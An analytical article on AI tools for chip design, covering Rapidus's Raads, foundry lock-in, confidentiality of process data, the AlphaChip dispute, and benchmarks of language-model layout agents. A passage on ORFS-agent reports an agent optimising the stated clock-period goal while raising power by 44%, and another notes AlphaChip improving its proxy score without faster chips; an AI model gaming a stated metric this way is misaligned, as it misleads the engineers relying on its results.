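The table draws on Rapidus's December 2025 announcement of the tools (Rapidus, 2025) and on *Raads*, a talk a Rapidus engineer gave eleven months earlier (Tsurusaki, 2025).

| Tool | Takes in | Produces | Planned release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | A specification in words or a block diagram | Verilog or similar code suited to Rapidus's 2 nm process | From 2026 |
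| Predictor | That code and the timing constraints | An early estimate of PPA | From 2026 |
| Navigator and Indicator | Designers' questions and problems | Guidance and quality checks | During 2026 |
| Manager | Code, cell libraries and constraints | A division of the chip into blocks, with a layout | During 2026 |
| Optimizer | Tool settings to vary | The settings with the best PPA | During 2026 |

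A customer who wanted the 16-bit multiplier could start Generator with a sentence or a sketch. In Tsurusaki's version of the process, a general model such as ChatGPT or Gemini expands the request into a detailed specification. Rapidus's own model then writes the code and a test bench that feeds inputs to the circuit and checks its outputs.

Predictor gives the person who wrote the Verilog an idea of how the layout will turn out. Today, a layout engineer has to obtain the cell library and tool licences, set up the tools, check that the flow runs, and search for decent settings to find this out. With Predictor, this work is already done. It runs synthesis, floorplanning, placement, the clock tree and coarse routing for many combinations of settings in parallel, and continues from the promising ones. It stops before detailed routing, so it would miss a problem like the one that spoiled the Open910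 processor's timing, unless Rapidus had trained it to predict such problems.

Manager decides where to cut a large chip into blocks. Suppose five teams lay out five blocks at the same time, and the blocks need 2, 2, 3, 3 and 8 weeks. The chip takes eight weeks because four teams wait for the fifth. If Manager could move the boundaries to make all five blocks equally difficult, each would take 3.6 weeks. Real blocks don't divide so neatly, but the example shows why Tsurusaki's slides describe balancing the difficulty of finishing each block, not only its size.

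Optimizer does the same kind of job as Cadence's Cerebrus. Tsurusaki expects Rapidus's machine-learning models to have an advantage because they can start from settings that worked in earlier designs. For example, ten settings with four possible values each give about a million combinations. Using experience to rule out two values for each setting would leave only 1,024.

Navigator is the nearest equivalent to TSMC's kit. Tsurusaki of Rapidus proposes that a language model learn from the foundry's design manual and know-how, the EDA vendors' manuals, and the customer's own specifications and review notes. He thinks expert advice is a good first use for it because advice, unlike code, doesn't have to be 100% correct. Ishimaru, also of Rapidus, describes the purpose in slides as replicating experts, so that several teams can work in parallel without waiting for the same few people.

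### Half the time, or a third

Rapidus and Cadence (2026) announced on 17 July that they would integrate Cadence's InnoStack agent into Rapidus's Raads. InnoStack coordinates the design steps from early planning to signoff. Two Raads tools, Navigator and Indicator, were released with the announcement and already work with InnoStack. According to I-Connect007, Rapidus is aiming for "up to a 2X improvement" in design time over traditional flows.

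The headline of DIGITIMES's *Rapidus結盟益華電腦導入代理AI 力拚晶片設計時間縮短3倍* (2026) instead gives a threefold cut in design time, to a third of the original. The companies' own figure is more reliable and matches Rapidus's earlier statements. In January 2025, Tsurusaki gave a target of cutting design time by 50%. Rapidus repeated that target in December and added a 30% cut in design costs.

Rapidus kept the 50% target the same when it added Cadence's agents, so it probably chose the figure as a goal for the whole service rather than deriving it from tests of the tools. It has not published measured results from a project or explained how the individual tools add up to 50%.

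According to the formula for project length, tools that work three times as fast must cover 75% of the design work to halve the time, and tools five times as fast must cover about 63%. Physical implementation alone probably doesn't make up that much of the work, so the target depends on Generator and Predictor shortening the earlier stages as well. To cut the time to a third, tools three times as fast would have to cover everything, including verification.

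Customers may not be able to test these tools on a real chip yet. Tsurusaki expected most of them by the end of 2025, but Rapidus later moved the first releases to 2026, to accompany the PDK. *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed*, a Futurum analyst's note based on a company briefing, reports that the factory's machines are running but the PDK is not yet ready to ship. Without the PDK, customers can try the tools but cannot produce a layout for manufacture.

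### Intel and Samsung

Intel and Samsung rely more on the EDA vendors. On 27 July 2026, Cadence (2026) announced that Intel had certified its AI-driven flows for the 18A-P and 14A nodes. The flows cover synthesis, place and route, timing, power, physical verification and analogue design. At the same time, Intel certified Synopsys's AI-powered flows for 14A, according to Synopsys (2026), and Siemens's Calibre and Solido, according to Siemens (2026).

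Customers get Intel's knowledge through the PDK and through tools that vendors have adjusted to the process. "AI-driven" doesn't mean that Intel has written a package of advice for agents. Cadence and Intel signed a multi-year agreement in June to develop 14A and its design tools together. Cadence says its agentic flows will help with this work, so agents may influence the process files before any customer receives them.

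Synopsys (2026) offers flows that it describes as production-ready for the second and third generations of Samsung's 2-nanometre process. Cadence and Samsung Foundry (2026) used stronger wording, announcing certification of "agentic AI" flows for the second generation. The tools Cadence lists for this node include conventional programs that an agent would operate, such as Innovus for layout and Tempus for timing, and an optimiser, Cerebrus, that finds good settings. The certification is therefore little evidence of how well an agent would use these tools.

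| Foundry and node | Source of process knowledge | Source of the agent | What customers can use now |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC A14 | TSMC, through the PDK and later the ADK | Cadence or Synopsys | PDK version 0.9 and certified flows, but not the ADK |
| Rapidus 2 nm | Rapidus, through Raads | Cadence, working with Navigator and Indicator | At most early versions of the tools, if the PDK is still unfinished |
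| Intel 18A-P and 14A | Intel's PDK and the vendors' adjusted flows | The vendors' general agents | Certified flows, with early 14A projects by arrangement |
| Samsung second-generation 2 nm | Samsung's PDK and the vendors' adjusted flows | The vendors' general agents | Production-ready flows |

TSMC would hand over a kit for the vendor's agent to use, while Rapidus puts much of its advice inside its own tools, which the agent can consult. Rapidus can therefore keep its documents private and release only answers. But it also has to build and maintain the tools, which is a lot of work for a company that has yet to ship a PDK.

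### What already ties a design to a foundry

Faisal is concerned that a faster route onto A14 could make it harder for customers to leave TSMC, since the company has indicated that the kit will remain exclusive. But moving a finished design to another foundry is already slow and expensive. Engineers can reuse the Verilog almost unchanged, along with most of the tests of its logic, but they have to redo nearly everything they produced from the Verilog.

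The netlist uses one foundry's cells. Another foundry's AND gate has a different size, delay and power, and that foundry may have no equivalent of a Boost Cell. The synthesis tool can produce a new netlist in hours, but timing closure starts over. Any customer-designed cells or memories also need new timing data, which means simulating each one at many voltages and temperatures. Rapidus (2024) describes this characterisation as expensive, and signed an agreement with Synopsys to reduce how often it has to be repeated while the process is still changing.

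Licensed circuit blocks can be a bigger obstacle. Most large chips contain blocks from outside suppliers for connections such as PCIe or USB. These include analogue circuits drawn for one process, so a customer who switches needs a version for the new one. In July 2026, Synopsys offered such blocks for Intel's 18A and 18A-P but was still extending the range to 14A. If a block is missing, the customer has to wait for it, pay to have it developed or design a replacement. Futrell (2026), in *Intel 14A Design Ecosystem Gains Support from Major EDA Partners*, says the supply of blocks may be as important as the certified tools.

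The layout also has to follow different rules, and sometimes has to be planned differently. Intel's 14A delivers power from the back of the chip, while the first version of TSMC's A14 delivers it from the front. A customer moving from one to the other would have to replace the whole power grid. Synopsys' *Process Design Kits* explains that Intel's earlier form of backside power required new methods of layout, routing and verification throughout the design flow.

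Finally, the customer has to qualify the new chip, which means paying for masks, waiting for the first chips, and testing them at different temperatures and over long periods. If the chip goes into a car or a data centre, the chip's buyer may want to repeat its own tests. None of this depends much on how quickly the layout was finished.

### What the kit would add

The ADK adds almost nothing to these costs for a chip already in production at TSMC, because a customer who switched would have to discard the A14 layout and its scripts whether an agent or an engineer had produced them.

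The kit could matter more when a customer chooses a foundry for its next chip. Suppose layout takes four and a half months by hand, and an agent with the ADK is three times as fast, finishing in a month and a half. At a rival foundry with no such kit, the same vendor's agent is only twice as fast and takes two and a quarter months. By switching, the customer would lose about three weeks of the three months that the agent and the kit save together. The gap would be wider if foundry advice made more of a difference, as the EvoDRC results suggest it might, and would disappear if the rival supplied equally good advice.

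Relying on the agent over several chips could also make switching foundries harder, though less visibly. Engineers who have spent years adapting scripts for TSMC's nodes learn skills they can apply elsewhere, such as how to tell a congestion problem from a weak cell. If the agent makes these diagnoses, more of that experience ends up in its records instead of with the engineers. The records would mix TSMC's confidential guidelines with the customer's own lessons, so the customer might not be allowed to use them for an Intel or Samsung chip.

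Exclusivity is not unusual. A PDK also describes only one foundry's process, and Rapidus has designed Raads for its own 2-nanometre node. Switching could cost less if foundries wrote their advice in a common format that any vendor's agent could read, but none of them appears to have proposed one.

Raads could similarly make it harder for customers to leave Rapidus. Tsurusaki's slides show Raads's machine-learning models being trained further on each customer design, so that the next design reaches its targets sooner. A customer that had already designed three chips for Rapidus would lose that advantage if it switched foundries.

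### Whether agents could make moving cheaper

Agents might also make it easier to leave TSMC. The company already automates part of a related job, moving analogue circuits between its own nodes. It says engineers used to migrate and verify these designs by hand at every step. Its migration flow now speeds up transferring the circuit diagram, reusing the layout and optimising the result.

To move an amplifier to a new node, for example, the software replaces each transistor in the circuit diagram with its counterpart at that node and gives it a starting size. The circuit won't behave quite as before, so an optimiser changes the sizes and simulates the amplifier until its gain, speed and power are acceptable. The software then keeps the arrangement of the old layout, such as two transistors placed side by side because they must match, and redraws the shapes to fit the new node's rules. A version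 for radio-frequency circuits moves designs from TSMC's N6 node to N4PRF. It also has to produce new passive components such as coils, whose behaviour depends on the exact shape of the metal.

Samsung's partners have done similar work. Synopsys (2025) developed a flow with Samsung for moving the diagrams of analogue blocks from the SF4 process to SF2, and Converge Digest reports that Cadence demonstrated a migration from Samsung's 4-nanometre process to its 2-nanometre one. This is reasonable evidence that software can take over much of the routine work, especially since analogue circuits are usually harder to move than digital ones.

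But all three examples stay within one foundry, which has the data for both nodes and wants the move to succeed. To match transistors across foundries, somebody has to work with confidential data from both. The new foundry has a reason to help but can't see its competitor's files, and the old one has no reason to share them.

A new foundry can avoid the problem by starting from the Verilog, which belongs to the customer. According to Futurum, Rapidus plans to let customers bring a design they already make at 7, 5 or 4 nanometres. Predictor would translate it to Rapidus's process and forecast its PPA before the customer commits to a full design. Rapidus doesn't manufacture at any of those older nodes, so these customers would come from other foundries. Futurum argues that this reduces the work of considering a new foundry "from a full design study to a data exchange".

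A forecast from Rapidus's Predictor would be useful even to a customer who stays with TSMC, because a credible alternative helps in price negotiations. But Rapidus wants the order, and nobody can compare the forecast with finished chips yet. The only source for this use of Predictor is a Futurum note written partly with AI, though it fits Rapidus's statement that the tool takes in code and constraints.

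The table lists the existing ties alongside the likely effects of the kit and of agents in general. The last two columns are inferences from what each kind of work involves.

| Tie to the old foundry | Does the ADK add to it? | Could agents weaken it? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard cells | No | Yes, by repeating synthesis and timing closure with new cells |
| Licensed blocks | No | Somewhat, if suppliers can migrate their blocks faster |
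| Design rules and power grid | Not for a finished chip | Yes, by producing the new layout |
| Scripts and know-how | Yes, through reliance on TSMC's advice | Yes, if the new foundry offers advice of its own |
| Qualification | No | Very little, because it needs real chips |

Agents therefore seem likely to make the layout part of a move cheaper at every foundry, whether or not TSMC shares its kit. Several of the agents are also portable. Cadence works with all four foundries, so a customer that learned to use InnoStack on a TSMC chip could keep using it after moving. The waits for a licensed block and for the first chips would then make up a larger share of the total cost of switching.

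### Keeping process data secret

Foundries share their process data under confidentiality agreements, which limit who may see the files and what they may do with them. TSMC puts its reference flows behind a customer login and gives selected EDA partners additional technical information to test their tools with. Those vendors already hold secrets from several competing foundries and have to keep them separate.

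A conventional checker reads the rule file on the customer's own computer and reports the violations. A language model receives the rules as text, which creates new ways for them to leak. If another company runs the model, that company may keep the rules in its logs, even if the confidentiality agreement doesn't allow it to see them. The model may also repeat a spacing limit in a summary that an engineer forwards to a contractor who isn't authorized to know it.

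Training a model on a foundry's data is harder to undo than putting the data in a prompt. When a project ends, the customer can delete the PDK and the agent's notes, but it cannot reliably remove one foundry's rules from a model that has learned them. If a company trains a model on its A14 layouts and later uses it for an Intel chip, the model might suggest a wire spacing or cell arrangement learned from TSMC's process, without any sign of where the idea came from. Keeping a separate copy of the model for each foundry would prevent this, but each copy would learn from fewer designs.

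*Cadence reveals Maestro, fine-tuned AI models* (Downing, 2026) reports that Cadence has developed Maestro, a set of language models specifically for its chip-design agents, with early access for selected customers in the last quarter of 2026. Cadence claims up to 30% better results than with a general-purpose model and up to five times the token efficiency. Customers can run Maestro on their own premises and train it further on their own designs and data. Running it locally keeps the data inside the company, but doesn't settle whether the customer may train on files that belong to a foundry.

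OpenShell secures the agents that Synopsys (2026) showed in July, and TSMC's proposed orchestration agent would run at the customer's site. All these arrangements restrict where the data can go. None of the companies appears to have published terms covering which models may read a foundry's files, how long a model's operator may keep them, or who owns a model trained on them.

Rapidus's Generator may send a customer's product idea to ChatGPT or Gemini before Rapidus's own model writes any code, so the customer's secrets are the first at risk. It is unclear from Tsurusaki's slides whether a model retrained on one customer's design would serve only that customer or others too. A shared model would improve faster, but competitors designing AI chips at Rapidus would then be helping each other finish sooner.

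## What public experiments have measured

Confidentiality also limits outside research, so most experiments whose methods can be inspected use open process kits and small circuits. AlphaChip, Google's program for arranging the blocks of a chip, is an exception. Google developed it on its own commercial chips, and researchers have argued about the results ever since, partly because nobody else has those circuits.

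### How AlphaChip works

AlphaChip places macros, such as memories, in the floorplan of a block. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and learns from a score which ones to repeat. It is not a language model and does not operate layout tools. In June 2021, a Google team reported in *Nature* that AlphaChip could produce floorplans in under six hours as good as or better than those of human experts.

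The program divides a block into a grid and places the macros one at a time. After the last one, a simpler method places clusters of standard cells, and the program calculates a score called the proxy cost, which combines estimates of wire length, cell density and congestion. The program uses this score instead of the real PPA because running a full layout after every attempt would take far too long.

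Google pre-trained AlphaChip on 20 other blocks so that it would start a new block with some experience. In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) call this pre-training the method's key advantage. On Ariane, an open-source processor, the pre-trained version took 6 hours to reach a quality that a version without pre-training approached only after 48.

The *Nature* paper compared AlphaChip with human experts, an academic placement program called RePlAce, and simulated annealing. Simulated annealing starts from an arrangement of the macros and makes small random changes. It keeps the changes that improve the arrangement. To avoid getting stuck too early, it also keeps some that make it worse, but fewer as it goes on.

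Google has since used AlphaChip in its AI chips. Goldie and colleagues count 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in the next generation, Trillium. This is good evidence that the layouts were usable, because Google had little reason to make its own chips worse. But outsiders can't tell from these counts how well another method would have done on the same blocks.

### The dispute over the comparison

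*An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) tested AlphaChip's method on public designs. In the paper's first version, simulated annealing and human experts generally did better than AlphaChip. A journal accepted a much larger version in December 2025.

Between the two, Igor Markov published a critique in *Communications of the ACM*. He compared the *Nature* results with the first reassessment and with an unpublished study by another Google team, which had also favoured annealing. He accused the *Nature* authors of selective reporting and probable data leakage, which would mean that test circuits had influenced the training. Goldie and colleagues deny this. They say Markov had no new data, had co-written the unpublished study, and worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. *Nature* investigated and published an addendum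 in September 2024, which Goldie and colleagues say upheld the work.

Most of their reply concerns the way the first reassessment ran AlphaChip. The table lists their main objections and what Cheng and colleagues changed.

| Objection to the first test | Change in the updated test | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | Used the pre-trained model that Google released in 2024, and also trained their own | Only Google can repeat the training on its TPU blocks |
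| Too little computing power: 26 processes gathering experience instead of 512, and 8 graphics processors instead of 16 | 256 processes, still 8 graphics processors | Google's earlier advice suggests that this slows training without harming the result |
| Training stopped too early | 400 rounds instead of the suggested 200, with repeats after failures | Some runs still failed to settle |
| Old nodes, 45 and 12 nm | Added two sets of 7 nm designs | Google's public 7 nm circuit lacks the data for a full timing check |

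The updated test still favoured the older methods. These are the results for BlackParrot, a four-core processor, in the open 7-nanometre kit ASAP7, after complete routing:

| Method | Proxy cost (lower is better) | Wire length | Worst slack | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained by Google | 0.908 | 8.9 m | −201 ps | 58 hours |
| Simulated annealing | 0.808 | 7.3 m | −120 ps | 10 hours |
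| Human experts | 1.186 | 6.5 m | −89 ps | Under 12 hours |

The human layout had the worst proxy cost but the best wire length and timing. Cheng and colleagues also found that proxy cost was a poor guide to final results in a separate test of 30 AlphaChip placements of Ariane. The correlation between the placements' rankings by proxy cost and by worst slack, a measure of timing, was 0.05, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The correlation between the rankings by proxy cost and by wire length was 0.40. AlphaChip can therefore improve its proxy cost without producing a faster chip.

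Annealing gave shorter wires than pre-trained AlphaChip in seven of nine combinations of design and process kit, but AlphaChip had less total lateness (the sum of all negative slacks) in more than half. Cadence's commercial macro placer gave the shortest wires in eight of the nine. On BlackParrot in ASAP7, Cadence's placer needed 6.1 metres of wire and finished in 39 minutes.

Goldie and colleagues consider it unfair to compare a 2020 method with later commercial software. They report a blind internal study from May 2020 in which AlphaChip beat one commercial placer by 13 blocks to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. Licence terms prevented them from publishing the comparison. Cheng and colleagues respond that the Cadence placer already existed at the time, and that its 2019 and 2020 versions gave similar results on Ariane.

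The evidence on pre-training is mixed. Pre-training brought no clear gain in speed on Ariane, which has 133 macros. On an enlarged version with 532 macros, training from scratch failed, while Google's pre-trained model reached a usable result. Annealing produced wires about 12% shorter than that model's, by an early estimate, and took 10 hours instead of 189.

Neither side is neutral, since Kahng is also the senior author of RePlAce. But his group published its scripts and test designs, so others can check its claims. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction of the *Nature* results by anyone else. Researchers still build on the idea. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticises AlphaChip for needing too many practice attempts, and favours learning the score itself from expert layouts.

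### An agent that tunes OpenROAD

Kahng's group also built *ORFS-agent* (Ghose, Kahng and colleagues, 2025), one of the best-documented language-model agents for layout. It adjusts up to 12 settings in the open-source OpenROAD flow, including the clock period, the utilisation, the space around cells and the size of the groups in the clock tree.

One round of its loop works as follows:

1. OpenROAD lays out the circuit 25 times in parallel, each time with different settings.
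2. The agent's software collects the results in a table. If a run has not finished routing in time, it uses the wire length after the clock-tree step instead.
3. The language model calls small analysis programs to find out which settings affect the result.
4. It can then call a statistical optimiser, which predicts the outcome of untried settings and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. This might produce 200 candidates.
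5. The agent narrows these to 25 and writes the files for the next round.

After 24 rounds, the agent has used 600 runs. The language model helps choose which analysis to run and interpret the settings, but conventional optimisation is still used for part of the task.

Ghose and colleagues tested the agent on a small processor called Ibex, an AES encryption circuit and a JPEG image compressor. They laid out each design in ASAP7 and in SKY130, an open kit for SkyWater's 130-nanometre process. They compared it with OpenROAD's default settings and with OR-AutoTuner, a conventional optimiser that had 1,000 runs.

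For Ibex in ASAP7, with equal weight on wire length and speed, the results were:

| Method | Runs | Wire length | Shortest clock period the layout could meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 1 | 115,285 µm | 1,361 ps |
| OR-AutoTuner | 1,000 | 100,837 µm | 1,192 ps |
| Agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 600 | 99,537 µm | 1,181 ps |

When the agent had only one goal at a time, it cut wire length by an average of 20% or the clock period by 16% across the six cases, compared with the defaults. OR-AutoTuner, which doesn't use a language model, achieved nearly the same reductions, 19% and 15%.

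The remaining lead is also smaller than the normal variation between runs. When Ghose and colleagues repeated the Ibex experiment 20 times with another model, Kimi K2.5, the wire length varied from 102,623 micrometres in the worst run to 97,269 in the second best. OR-AutoTuner's single result falls inside that range.

The saving in runs is more convincing. Ghose and colleagues score the joint goal as the average of wire length and clock period, each as a fraction of its default value. After 200 runs, the agent averaged 0.864, better than the 0.878 that OR-AutoTuner reached after 1,000. Saving runs matters more on a large chip, where each run is slow. If each run took eight hours, the full 24 rounds would take eight days and require 25 copies of the layout tool running at once.

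Results also depend on the goal the agent is given. When an agent using the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 was told to optimise only the clock period of Ibex, it shortened the period by 8% but raised power by 44%. Ghose and colleagues warn that stronger models can optimise the stated goal more aggressively and make other quantities worse, so engineers have to state the limits explicitly.

### A processor from a 219-word specification

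ORFS-agent starts with finished Verilog. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) describe an agent from their company, Verkor, that also wrote the Verilog. They gave it a 219-word specification for a simple RISC-V processor, along with manuals, a software model of the instruction set, and OpenROAD. It produced a layout file within twelve hours.

The agent wrote and checked a design proposal, then wrote and tested each module. It ran programs on the simulated processor and compared every result with the software model. In one case, the third value the processor stored was wrong. The agent traced the error to a jump. The processor had already fetched the next instruction in sequence and executed it instead of discarding it.

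Once the tests passed, the agent used OpenROAD's timing reports to revise the Verilog. It produced layouts for several versions, some of which lost one clock cycle at each jump and others two, to compare their overall speed. The best version met timing at 1.48 GHz, about 8% below the 1.6 GHz in the specification.

Verkor calls the result "tape-out ready", but nobody could manufacture it as it stands, because ASAP7 describes an imaginary manufacturing process. The speed comes from timing analysis, and the score on CoreMark, a standard processor test, comes from simulation. The layout is 70 micrometres on a side and leaves out the caches. The specification assumes that signals from outside arrive 70% of the way through each clock cycle. A manufactured chip would need real memories that meet this limit, connections to the outside world, and tests of the finished silicon. Krishna and colleagues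 compare the processor's calculated speed with that of an old Intel Celeron, which was a manufactured product.

According to the report, the language models sometimes treated Verilog, in which all parts of a circuit work at once, like software that runs line by line. The agent once concluded that fewer dependent lines of code would make a faster circuit. Timing reports eventually led to corrections, but such errors used up time and tokens. The agent also needed a precise specification. Without an explicit limit on clock cycles per instruction, it sometimes built a much slower processor.

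Some people in the industry objected that the models might have learned from open RISC-V processors in their training data. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) dismisses this objection, but its new main example answers it better than the first did. An updated agent spent 80 hours on an accelerator for TurboQuant, a method for compressing a language model's working memory that Google had announced only that March. The team knew of no existing hardware for TurboQuant. The agent fitted the design to an FPGA, and the area given for TSMC's 16-nanometre process is an estimate.

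Only one of the four new designs, an AES encryption core, has an ASAP7 layout. It reaches 3.2 gigahertz for a typical chip, but a commercial project would also have to check slow chips. The report presents the core's 60-stage structure as the agent's choice, but the engineers had already told the agent in their instructions that the FPGA version would be too slow in ASAP7 and that it should divide certain parts into many stages. TSMC promises to put this kind of process-specific advice in the ADK.

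The two Verkor reports show that an agent can complete the whole sequence at least once on designs of this size. Neither gives a success rate or compares the agent with engineers doing the same job.

### Where agents fail

Benchmarks with many tasks are better for estimating how often agents succeed. *TicTacBench* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 small circuits that missed their timing targets after layout. The agents could rewrite the Verilog, check that the circuit still did the same job, and run a limited number of timing analyses before layout. They could not run the layout, because in real projects that takes too long to repeat freely. The researchers then laid out each revised circuit with open-source tools and checked its timing.

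The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.4, fixed 16 of the 30 circuits. Agents using models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 came next, fixing about 12 each. All eight agents failed to fix the same seven circuits. Newer models would probably do better, but the ways these agents failed are still informative.

One task was an 8-bit multiplier that added four partial sums in a single clock cycle. The worst failed attempt kept this long addition and ended with a slack of −1.73 nanoseconds, missing its timing target by that amount. The GPT-5.4 agent, the only one to succeed, moved the registers so that the circuit added the numbers in pairs in one cycle and combined the two results in the next, which shortened the computation in each cycle.

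Nearly half of the failures lacked a structural change of this kind. The agents rewrote an addition in a different style or tried similar adders, and the slow path stayed much the same. Weaker agents often read the timing report and then made a standard edit that had little to do with the path it listed. Others accepted a design because it met timing before layout, although wire delays could still make it miss timing afterward. Wang and colleagues used another language model to sort the failures, so the proportions are less reliable than the individual examples.

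TicTacBench tests a skill related to the one TSMC demonstrated, but it involves Verilog, which the ADK would not help with. *Bridging the Last Mile of Circuit Design* (2026) is closer to physical implementation. Its 145 tasks use OpenROAD and commercial tools from Synopsys and Cadence, and they include repairing design-rule violations and meeting PPA targets. The best success rate was about 65% when the agent had to meet one target, such as a certain clock speed, and 20% when it had to meet several together.

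This gap matters because real projects nearly always have several targets. An agent that only has to fix timing can use stronger cells and ignore the extra power they draw.

A benchmark can also be too easy. Li and colleagues took an Ethernet controller through the whole flow with a clock period of 10 nanoseconds, and it finished with 5.53 nanoseconds to spare. It could have run at more than twice the speed, so the result shows that the agents can operate the tools but hardly tests their ability to close timing. A small processor in the same set was a harder test. Its clock period was 5 nanoseconds, and it finished with only 0.02 nanoseconds to spare.

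### The same agent with and without documents

The tests most relevant to the ADK compare an agent given extra written knowledge with the same agent without it. ORFS-agent includes two such tests, TicTacBench includes one, and EvoDRC includes one on design-rule repair.

| Test | Extra knowledge | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORFS-agent, Ibex | Details of the process in the prompt | Wire length when optimised alone | 99,874 µm | 97,305 µm |
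| ORFS-agent, Ibex | Details of the process in the prompt | Clock period when optimised alone | 1,296 ps | 1,248 ps |
| ORFS-agent, six cases, 200 runs | Web pages and research papers | Combined score, lower is better | 0.864 | 0.861 |
| ORFS-agent, six cases, 600 runs | Web pages and research papers | Combined score, lower is better | 0.855 | 0.860 |
| TicTacBench, GPT-5.4 | Procedures for timing closure | Circuits fixed, out of 30 | 16 | 17 |
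| TicTacBench, DeepSeek V4 Flash | Procedures for timing closure | Circuits fixed, out of 30 | 10 | 13 |
| TicTacBench, MiniMax M2.7 | Procedures for timing closure | Circuits fixed, out of 30 | 7 | 11 |
| EvoDRC | Notes from repairing another circuit | Average share of violations removed | 51.0% | 83.6% |

The first test is the closest to TSMC's idea. Ghose and colleagues removed the language model's information about the process but left OpenROAD's process files in place, and the wires became 2.6% longer and the clock period 3.8% longer. They ran this comparison once, on one circuit, but both results were slightly worse than the worst of 20 ordinary runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation. When the agent optimised both quantities together, the loss was less clear because the clock period stayed well within the ordinary range.

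The paper also lists a much larger loss when the agent had no information about the process or the circuit. All six of those figures are identical to the results of a simpler version of the agent, with four settings and no optimisation tools, so they are poor evidence for the effect of the missing information.

Web search helped the agent a little at the start and slightly hurt its results by the end. The agent searched for terms such as the name of the process kit, found overlapping pages, and stopped searching after the eighth round. By then it could learn more about the circuit from its own runs than from a general web page. If the ADK works in a similar way, it might reduce the number of early attempts without improving the final layout much, which would still be valuable when each attempt takes a night. But TSMC's guidelines should be more specific than anything the agent could find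 on the web.

The TicTacBench procedures included identifying the slow path before editing and dropping any edit that did not change it. They helped the weaker models most, perhaps because GPT-5.4 already worked this way. But Wang and colleagues derived the procedures from failures on the same 30 circuits, so the agents' advice was based partly on the test itself. Each agent also had only one attempt per circuit, so a difference of one circuit could easily be luck.

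EvoDRC has the largest effect. It is a fairer test in one respect, because its notes came from a different circuit. Its task also depends on the details of the process, since a repair must satisfy a particular rule, whereas a tuning agent can learn a good utilisation by trying several. If this explains the larger effect, the ADK would help most with design rules and similar details, and least with settings an optimiser can find by itself.

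For analogue circuits, *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (2026) compares an agent that starts from a specification with one that also receives an existing design to adapt. That design was made for a commercial 65-nanometre process, and the new one is for SKY130. The commercial design kit is covered by a confidentiality agreement, so the researchers removed the layout and all process-specific numbers before giving the design to the agent. The comparison can therefore measure the value of an earlier design's structure and methods, but not the value of the process data TSMC would supply.

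### Why results on open kits may not carry over to A14

SKY130 is a real process, but an old one with comparatively simple rules. ASAP7 is closer to modern nodes in size, but nobody can make a chip in it to test whether a layout that passes its checks would work. *AgenticPD* (2026), a paper on another layout agent, cites ASAP7 by its original title, a "7-nm finFET predictive process design kit". FinFET transistors have upright fins of silicon, while A14 uses nanosheets.

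An agent on A14 would also have to decide where to use Boost Cells and low-power cells, and avoid conflicts among a much larger set of rules. Its skill at setting the utilisation of a small processor in ASAP7 is weak evidence that it can do either. The test circuits are also small. Ibex has about 22,000 cells, while a block in a commercial processor can have a million or more, so the agent would lose far more time to a floorplan mistake on a commercial block.

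Cheng and colleagues placed the same designs in three kits, so their data give a direct idea of which results carry over from one process to another. For BlackParrot, AlphaChip's wires were 15% to 22% longer than those from annealing in all three. Timing was less consistent. AlphaChip's layout had half the total lateness of the annealing layout in the 45-nanometre kit but more than three times as much in ASAP7. A method that produces shorter wires in an open kit may well do so on A14 too, but its timing would have to be tested again.

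The results also depend on the layout tool. ORFS-agent's 20% cut in wire length is relative to OpenROAD's default settings. A customer on A14 would start from a commercial tool and a flow that TSMC has already tuned, which should leave less room for an agent to improve the result. *Automated QoR improvement in OpenROAD with coding agents* (2026) describes agents that improve results by rewriting OpenROAD's own code, whereas customers of Synopsys or Cadence can normally change only the settings and scripts.

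Researchers who use a commercial process can publish only part of what they find. Cheng and colleagues included GlobalFoundries' 12-nanometre process but gave the results as ratios, without the clock period, to protect the foundry's data. But since 2022, Cadence and Synopsys have let academics publish scripts for their tools, so others with a licence can repeat the experiments.

These tests may underestimate the value of documents. ASAP7, SKY130 and OpenROAD have public documentation, and language models have probably learned some of it in training, so a model can still use it when the process description is removed from the prompt. A model has learned far less about TSMC's A14, so the same kind of guidance could make a bigger difference there.
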